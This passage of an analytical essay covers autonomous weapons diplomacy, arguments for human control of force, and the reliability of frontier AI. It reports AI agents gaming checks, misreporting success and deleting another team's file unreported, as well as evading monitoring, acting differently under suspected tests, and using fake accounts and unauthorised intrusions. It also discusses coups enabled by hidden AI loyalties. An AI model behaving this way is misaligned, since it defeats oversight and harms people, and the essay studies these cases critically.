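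Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The account is much more specific about Russia than about the United States. JURIST reports that the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was sufficient. In September the US delegation had asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year, mainly to clarify how existing law applies, and it got something close to that. China had called only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

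The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward. The task does go beyond the group's last one, which called for only a list of elements. But each party keeps its veto, and the states that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 have not promised to accept a protocol in 2028.

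Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty in another forum, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. South Korea cautioned against splitting the work between forums, as did South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons could still stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

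### Votes and voluntary pledges

No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not legally binding. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The following year, its disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States now voting against it.

The US also changed its vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general, which it had supported in 2024. In 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation said the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution authorised a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to exchange views.

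The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) show a similar retreat. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* names Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. That declaration was not binding either.

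In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Unlike the Geneva text, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls for a responsible human chain of command, legal reviews, testing, oversight from senior officials for high-consequence uses, and training that lets personnel make informed judgments and guard against automation bias. It creates no legal obligations and has no inspectors.

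An early version of the declaration, from February 2023, also asked other states to adopt the nuclear commitment in the 2022 US posture review. The version that states endorsed from November 2023 left this out. A year later in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It covers only that decision, includes no means of verification, and, like the Senate draft, leaves out warning systems.

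### Five formulas compared

Most major military powers say that humans must keep some role, but they differ on what would violate that requirement. The table draws on the British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy, China's 2022 paper for the expert group, Russia's statement of September 2026 and Israel's earlier submissions to the talks. The last row covers proposals from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation and guardian of the Geneva Conventions, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

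| | The human's role | What the formula rules out beyond existing law |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Weapons without that involvement, judged case by case |
| China | Weapons stay under human control | Lethal weapons that run without any human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning |
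| Russia | Human control, in whatever form each state chooses | Nothing specific |
| Israel | Human judgment at stages across the weapon's life | Nothing specific |
| ICRC | Meaningful human control, with fixed limits on targets | Weapons that people trigger or that have people as their targets; attacks on objects that are not military by nature |

Only the ICRC's formula would forbid a drone that searches a trench line for enemy soldiers and attacks them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other four formulas could allow the drone if its operators could stop it and used it lawfully, although British officials might decide that a particular design had too little human involvement.

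The ICRC would also forbid autonomous attacks on objects that are military targets only because of their current use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Existing law allows a commander to attack the bus while it is carrying troops, but a munition trained to recognise such buses may attack it once the troops are gone.

The munition that looks for rocket launchers would pass the ICRC's test on targets, since a launcher is military by nature. The ICRC would still require limits on time and place, but not human approval of each strike. China's proposed ban would add little, because its paper presents the traits of an unacceptable weapon as a set, and a manufacturer could probably avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

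The ICRC's limits are easier to check than the others because an inspector can ask what a weapon's software treats as a target. "Context-appropriate" involvement, by contrast, depends on how a crew behaves when it uses the weapon. But a software update could add people to the target list after the inspection, so an inspector would need to see each new version of the software as well as the weapon.

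## Why should a human decide on the use of force?

The phrases governments use to describe the human role in the use of force leave out the reason for having one. That reason determines what kind of human role is enough. Naming a responsible commander is enough if the purpose is to have someone to blame, but not if the purpose is to have someone think about people before killing them. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have offered four main arguments for having a human decide, about responsibility, dignity, legal judgment and political power.

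### Responsibility

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI might do this because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom we should try when an AI does it.

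He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He calls this a minimal form of respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. It also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a crime that has no culprit. His second premise is that only three candidates could be responsible: the programmers, the officer who sent the weapon, and the machine. He tries to rule out each one.

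The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. We already blame commanding officers when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts that comparison for existing weapons, but thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer in a way we would take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

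If nobody can fairly take the blame, the first premise rules the weapon out. Philosophers call the missing culprit a responsibility gap.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can close the gap in responsibility because it already distributes responsibility among many people. On this view, the officer who launched the weapon, the superiors who set its mission and the officials who approved its design each answer for their own part. The law makes this difficult, a problem that Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, examined in a 2013 report to the UN. A commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if she knew or should have known that it was coming and failed to act, which may be impossible to prove if she cannot understand the weapon's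 software. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before each use, fitting the weapons with recorders and reviewing the footage after every lethal attack.

Sparrow anticipates this kind of solution. He argues that naming an officer in advance guarantees that someone can be held responsible, but may mean punishing her for something she could not control. The army then has to be unfair either to her or to the people its weapon killed.

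The dilemma arises only if the officer had no good way of knowing what the weapon might do. In that case, she was reckless to launch it, whatever it hit. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear full blame. The comparison also helps his critics, because we readily blame the adults who send children to fight. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and contends that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent assumption. It is certainly odd that the machine must be independent enough to relieve the officer of blame but not independent enough to bear any itself.

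A smaller gap remains. A court could convict the officer of recklessness, but nobody would be guilty of the much graver crime of deliberately bombing soldiers who have surrendered.

Human approval does not fully settle who is responsible for an attack. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires because an AI has labelled an icon as hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. A commander who approves the third launcher on an AI-ranked list of targets is in the same position.

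### Dignity

Even if someone can be held responsible for every death an army causes, the army might still wrong the people it kills. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) separates two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as people do. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines should have the power of life and death even if they can. The second question applies to enemy soldiers, whom the law allows a commander to kill, as well as to civilians.

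Heyns argues that dignity entitles each person to be treated as an individual rather than as an object. Killing someone can respect that right only if a human has considered whether force is necessary in that particular case. An autonomous weapon acts on a decision people made earlier about hypothetical targets, and it does not understand what a death means. Its victims are therefore treated as objects to be destroyed, even if the target was lawful and the shot accurate.

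His closest analogy is a mandatory death penalty, under which legislators decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, so the judge cannot consider the individual defendant. He also cares about the chance of mercy, which would be lost with a weapon built to attack whenever the law permits. In December 1943, the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down.

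Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reaches a stricter conclusion on legal grounds. He argues that people have authority to kill in war only if they consider whether the killing is justified, and that they cannot delegate this authority to something incapable of considering it. He therefore wants an informed human decision in "each and every use of force". The person must have enough time, training and information, because someone who presses a button as targets stream down a screen "may be no better than an automaton". This requirement matters for Human Rights Watch's version of the complaint, that algorithms "reduce people to data points", because a commander who approves strikes from a ranked list is also choosing among data points.

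One objection is that an artillery shell doesn't weigh anyone's life either. Gunners fire at map coordinates and kill people they never see, who can't plead with them. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier buried it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, argues that autonomous weapons show people no less respect than widely accepted weapons do.

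Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept the point about mines. Heyns told the United Nations that the lack of human deliberation was one of the reasons for banning mines. Shells are a harder case for opponents. Perhaps their best reply is that someone decided to attack the people in that trench on that day. But a colonel who sends an autonomous munition over one field for thirty minutes has also chosen a place and time, and she may know more about who is there than a gunner working from a map reference.

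In *Robots and respect*, the article that prompted the response, Sparrow conceded that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander is using the robot to kill, he wrote, what counts as respect is essentially a matter of convention. He still thought this was enough to justify a ban. Conventions of respect do matter in war. For example, the law protects the bodies of dead enemy soldiers, who can no longer be harmed. But a convention needs people to share it, and most of the governments building these weapons do not share this one.

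Heyns addresses the hardest case for his position, in which autonomous weapons clearly save civilian lives. He would still ban them if humans had no meaningful control, just as he would ban torture even where it might save lives. There is some legal precedent for considering more than the number of lives saved. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the people on board.

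However, the court was protecting innocent passengers, while Heyns's ban would protect the dignity of enemy soldiers partly at the expense of civilians. Heyns replies that autonomous weapons threaten civilians' rights too, since machines will still make errors and perhaps nobody will answer for them. That reply fails if the machines make far fewer errors than people and a commander does answer for them. Supporters of the ban would then have to persuade villagers near the front line that a human decision matters more than their safety.

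### Legal judgment

The rule of proportionality, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, is hard to reduce to a formula. In a report to the United Nations, Heyns observed that a target's value changes as the fighting goes on, and that lawyers explain the test with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith". Supporters of human control argue that a person must do the weighing, because it requires judgment about a particular situation that no fixed set of instructions can supply.

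Telling fighters from civilians can be just as difficult. Under ICRC guidelines that Asaro uses as an example, a civilian becomes a lawful target only through an act that is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. A farmer carrying a long metal tube across a field may be taking a rocket to a launcher or a pipe to his irrigation ditch. An observer has to work out what he intends to tell which.

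Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, believes that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress accept only the information that fits what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a possible reason the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also suggests that robots could watch the soldiers beside them and report abuses.

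He contrasts this with how soldiers behave. In a 2006 report from the US Army surgeon general on troops in Iraq, about 10 percent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, for instance by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

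These figures show how far people fall short, but not that machines would do better. They also describe troops who met civilians face to face, and many of those troops had lost friends. By contrast, an officer who approves a missile strike usually sits far from danger. Asaro notes that remote control already removes much of the pressure on soldiers without giving a machine the decision. If software could tell launchers from grain trucks better than people can, Asaro would have it advise the commander rather than replace her. Arkin lists unsolved problems, including how to put the law into a form a machine can reason with and how to make the machine recognise noncombatants.

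*Crimes of dispassion* questions whether a lack of emotion is an advantage. Fear and anger cause atrocities, but a calm system that processes people in bulk can cause them too. The paper argues that autonomous weapons would make killing more of an authorised routine, which dehumanises both the people who kill and those they target, and weakens moral restraint.

Much of this debate assumed that engineers would have to write the law into a machine as explicit rules. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would block any action that broke those rules, and Asaro replied that applying the law of war is nothing like playing chess. Language models weaken that reply, because they learn from legal argument and military history as well as explicit rules, and can discuss why a bridge matters more just before an offensive than a week later. If such a model came to judge proportionality well, humans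 would no longer be the only ones able to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.

But somebody would have to decide what judging well means. Heyns suggests a kind of Turing test, in which experts try to tell the results of human targeting from those of machine targeting. A model could pass by copying the experts' faults. Investigators can find out whether a wreck was a launcher by inspecting it, but they can't determine that way whether eleven civilian deaths were excessive for one command post. Reasonable commanders disagree about such cases, and the answer depends partly on how much weight a country gives to the lives of foreign civilians. A government should make that choice openly and answer for it, rather than inherit it from how a company happened to train its model.

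If a model had good judgment, an army could require both a commander and the model to approve each strike. The model could then stop an attack but never start one. This would save many of the lives that Arkin hopes to save, and Asaro should have no objection, since a human would still decide to kill. But a commander with a worse record than the model would need a very good reason to ask for permission to ignore it.

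### Restraint on power

Rulers who want to use force need people to carry it out. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, obey it slowly or tell a journalist about it. Heyns's 2013 report to the United Nations repeated the observation that robots do not "question their commanders or stage coups". If machines replace enough soldiers, a ruler no longer needs the soldiers' cooperation, and the public loses a check on the ruler.

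Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pressed this argument. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay names four tools that autocrats could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like autocracies. His main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed. In March, for example, he warned that a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones, as reported in Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10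 million-drone army* (2026).

In their summary of *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe that even dictators rely on others, because military force requires personnel. They worry that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could let a small group do without those people, even in an established democracy. The group could also hide loyalties to itself inside systems that everyone else trusts, or keep the most capable systems for its own use. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, a group that includes Amodei. Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning about future systems.

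But soldiers are not a dependable check. Armies have often fired on crowds when ordered to. In the surgeon general's survey that Arkin cites, 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. An engineer might add that a machine could be built that would refuse unlawful orders every time.

Neither point defeats the argument. Even rare refusals restrain a ruler, because he cannot be sure which units will obey, and a plot that needs thousands of people is hard to keep secret. A machine's refusals last only as long as the people who control its software want them to. A president could remove them from every drone overnight with one update. To get the same obedience from human soldiers, he would have to persuade, frighten or replace them unit by unit.

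Requiring human approval of every attack would do little to restrain a ruler if one approval can launch a whole swarm, because he needs only one loyal officer, or can give the approval himself. Requiring approval of each target restrains him more, because it takes time. A commander who had to approve one target for each of 10 million drones, at a minute per target, would need 19 years. To finish in a day, about 7,000 people would have to work around the clock. The ruler would need the cooperation of many people, but far fewer than in the army they would replace, and he could choose them for their loyalty or order them to approve targets without reviewing them.

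The check therefore depends on how many independent people an attack requires, and a rule about human approval does not set that number. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Governments could similarly give separate officials control over the drones, the software updates and the ammunition. The munition that searches farmland for launchers poses little danger of a coup, because a brigade with fifty of them still depends on drivers, mechanics and ammunition handlers, any of whom can refuse to take part.

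### What each argument requires

Perfect reliability in the last column of the table means the AI never misidentifies a target, always weighs civilian harm as a good commander would, and does exactly what its operators order.

| Argument | Human role it supports | If AI were perfectly reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named person who understands the weapon and answers for its use | Weaker, but someone must still answer for lawful deaths |
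| Dignity, according to Asaro | Informed approval of each use of force | Unchanged |
| Dignity, according to Heyns | Human deliberation somewhere in the process, perhaps only a real chance to override | Unchanged |
| Legal judgment | Approval wherever people judge better than machines | Mostly gone |
| Restraint on power | Many independent people who can refuse | Stronger |

Only Asaro's argument requires approval of every attack in all circumstances. Heyns writes that deliberation need not precede "every individual release of force". He even allows that programming the weapon and keeping the ability to override it might be enough, if events move slowly enough for a person to step in. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison to the mandatory death penalty, because programmers also decide in advance. Without this concession, though, his argument would rule out much ordinary artillery.

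The argument from legal judgment supports human approval in some places but not others. In a town, where a farmer with a pipe may look like a fighter with a rocket, the judgment has to be made close to the attack. In an area without civilians, as Heyns accepts, the person who chose the area has already made most of the judgment the law requires. Better software would reduce the number of places where the argument supports approval, so a permanent rule should not rest on this argument alone.

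Even if autonomous weapons were perfectly reliable, there would still be some need for a person to be responsible for their use. There would be no wrongful attacks to explain, but Sparrow's premise also covers lawful killing, and a dead soldier's relatives could still ask who sent the weapon and why. A commander who ordered the mission could answer them without having approved the particular strike.

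The need to restrain power is the one argument for human judgment that gets stronger as the technology improves, because a weapon that reliably follows orders will also follow those of someone who seizes power illegally. Engineers could make the weapon refuse unlawful orders, but then whoever defines "unlawful" would decide when the army fights.

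## Are frontier models reliable enough to act without human approval?

The argument from legal judgment depends on how well machines perform. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), Amodei wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to help make the models more reliable. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026), but did not address whether the models are reliable.

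Amodei was defending his company's contract terms, but his claim is empirical and others can test it. It concerns the models of February 2026 and could become outdated. Anthropic and its rivals have since released much stronger models.

A model can be unreliable because it cannot do a task, as when it mistakes a grain truck for a launcher. It can also be unreliable because it does something other than the task, such as taking a shortcut that passes the automated checks on its work. Most of the public evidence concerns these shortcuts or the strategic advice that models give in simulated crises, and very little concerns recognising targets.

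### Simulated wars

The early war-game studies used models that are now long outdated. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as decision-makers for rival nations while another model worked out the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated at first. Peaceful moves were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive and that small changes to the scenario changed the models' behavior.

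*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more elaborate game, run at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

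At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

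The 95 percent figure reflects accidents as well as the models' choices. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a move with a more escalatory one, and this happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident. In one case it had chosen strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

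*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, found nuclear use to be much rarer. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

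The two results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. The remaining difference probably comes from the story that builds up over a game, including rivalries, losses and sometimes a deadline.

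Inconsistency may matter more than average aggression to anyone who wants to rely on such a model. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

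The wording of a prompt also affects models' decisions. In a simulated crisis over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models tested escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while a prompt emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of a single launch decision and found that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

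Games like these can show that a model's restraint is fragile, but not how often a deployed system would fail. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and a model that threatens nuclear war while playing a risk-taking leader may only be playing the part well. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and software, and staff officers could ask it to explain its advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so they could not say whether generals would have been more consistent. The results apply most directly to planning software; none of these studies tested whether a model can tell a launcher from a truck. If a brigade's staff can change a model's advice by mentioning a deadline, they should ask the same question several ways before trusting the answer.

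### Agents that take shortcuts

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents running newer models cheat in 25 scenarios involving ordinary work. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring software, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

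Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. These rates vary too much to support a single claim about the reliability of "frontier AI". An army that chose Gemini 3.8 Flash over GPT-6.2 Astra could get nearly eighty times as much cheating. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

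In a military version of this failure, an officer might tell an agent to clear the backlog of unverified targets by evening, and the agent might mark them all as verified. Gray Swan did not test anything like that, so its percentages do not apply to such a case. But Faisal also describes Anthropic research from August, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is some reason to suspect that models that cheat on office chores could also misbehave in other work.

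Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Such claims would be particularly dangerous in a military that relies on approvals. Military errors can also be harder to correct, because a strike, unlike most faulty code changes, cannot be undone.

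A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a broader but less direct view. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

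METR's reasoning matters for weapons, even though METR was not assessing them, because reassurance based on a model's limited capability weakens with each better model. A stronger model might recognise launchers more accurately but also be better at hiding that it took a shortcut.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these test results are a guide to real use only if a model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90 of 100 trials and cheats in 1 percent of those, but cheats in 20 percent of the other 10. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 2.9 percent. If the model suspected nothing in real use, it would cheat 20 percent of the time, and testers could not tell this from their results.

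Researchers already disagree about how to interpret improvements in models' behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

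A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set the test up wrongly and the systems were real. These cases were rare, and Anthropic found no others as serious in a search of about 481 million transcripts. But armed forces train on the same screens and networks that they fight with, and a model that mistook a real alert for an exercise could take risks that nobody intended.

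Testers can reduce the problem by replaying recorded missions and by studying logs from real use, as Zhang did. No such logs exist for a weapon that no army has yet used in combat.

### What war adds

Unlike a programming agent, a military AI faces an enemy who tries to fool it and will keep changing tactics until something works. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In the November 2026 round, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. Even at 0.3 percent, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. An enemy who found a paint pattern that made the AI mistake launchers for grain trucks could then use it on every launcher.

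In war, it is also often hard to find out whether a model's answer was right. Programmers can run their code and see within seconds whether it works, but after a missile hits a vehicle behind enemy lines, an analyst may have only a blurred image of burning metal. If nobody discovers that the model misidentified the vehicle, its error goes into the records as a success, and engineers may even train the next version on it.

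Battlefield conditions also change faster than engineers can collect test data. Engineers who trained a model to detect launchers using summer footage have little idea how it will perform in snow or smoke, or against a vehicle the enemy introduced last week. People also struggle with unfamiliar scenes, but an officer who cannot make sense of an image can say so and wait for another drone. Software can do the same only if it detects its own uncertainty, which is hardest when the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

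The last difference is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose an army makes 1,000 decisions a day about whether a vehicle is a launcher, and that over many days officers and a model are each wrong 2 percent of the time. The table compares two extremes.

| | Officers with independent errors | Copies of one model with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of errors | Each decision has its own 2 percent chance of being wrong | Each day has a 2 percent chance of conditions that fool every copy |
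| Average per day | 20 errors | 20 errors |
| Typical day | Usually between 11 and 29 errors | No errors |
| Worst days | More than 40 errors almost never | 1,000 errors on one day in 50 |
| After a second check by the same means | 0.4 errors on average | Still 20 errors on average |

The officers make mistakes every day, so their commander learns to expect them, while the model looks perfect for weeks and then fails everywhere at once. A second officer catches nearly all of the first one's errors, because both are wrong about the same vehicle only 0.04 percent of the time, but a second copy of the model catches none of the model's errors. A 20-day trial would also favour the model, since it would have about a two-in-three chance of including no bad day.

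Reality lies between these extremes. Officers who work from the same outdated map make the same mistake, and copies of a model do not always agree. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is partly random, and an army could reduce random errors by asking a model several times and taking the majority answer, but this would not help with a flaw that affects every run. A more realistic flaw might involve one make of truck. If 200 of the day's vehicles were of that make and conditions triggered the flaw on one day in ten, the model would again average 20 errors a day, but it would make 200 on some days and none on the others.

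One agent's failure can also spread to the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. If one agent identified targets, another estimated civilian harm and a third checked their work, the army could not assume that the third would be independent.

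Engineers can fix a flaw shared by every copy of a model with a single update, while retraining a thousand officers takes much longer. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and the shortage of ground truth makes that slow.

### The case for autonomy now

Navies already trust the Phalanx gun to fire without human approval because its job is narrow. It targets fast objects flying at a ship, usually over open water, where few civilian objects move like a missile. Engineers have had decades to test it on that one job, and waiting for a person to approve a shot could mean losing the ship.

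This is a good answer to anyone who thinks no machine should ever fire without a human approving the particular shot. It does not refute Amodei, whose claim was about frontier AI. Phalanx does not run on a language model, so its record is no evidence of how a general-purpose model would choose among vehicles in a farming district. It does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which a frontier model helps engineers write and test the software for a narrow weapon but does not select the targets itself.

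Supporters of autonomy can also point to the speed of improvement. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. The best models now cheat so rarely that a test of 25 scenarios can hardly measure the rate. If target recognition improved at a similar pace, a judgment from February 2026 would soon be out of date. Progress has been uneven, though. According to XenoSpectrum, both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5, a highly capable model, to be the most aggressive of those they tested.

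A reasonable way to decide when Amodei's claim no longer holds is to ask for evidence about one job at a time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials must resemble the conditions of use and include opponents trying to fool the model. Three thousand images of the same field would be weak evidence, because one hidden flaw could affect all the results. Testers would have to show this reliability again after any update that might change the model's behaviour.

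None of the studies described here comes close to that standard for selecting targets, so Amodei's claim still held in December 2026 for general-purpose models working in varied conditions. It will probably stop being true sooner for some jobs than for others. A model might be reliable enough to confirm a radar transmitter on a warship at sea without human approval years before it can do the same for a launcher among farm vehicles.

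## Does a human in the loop lead to better decisions?

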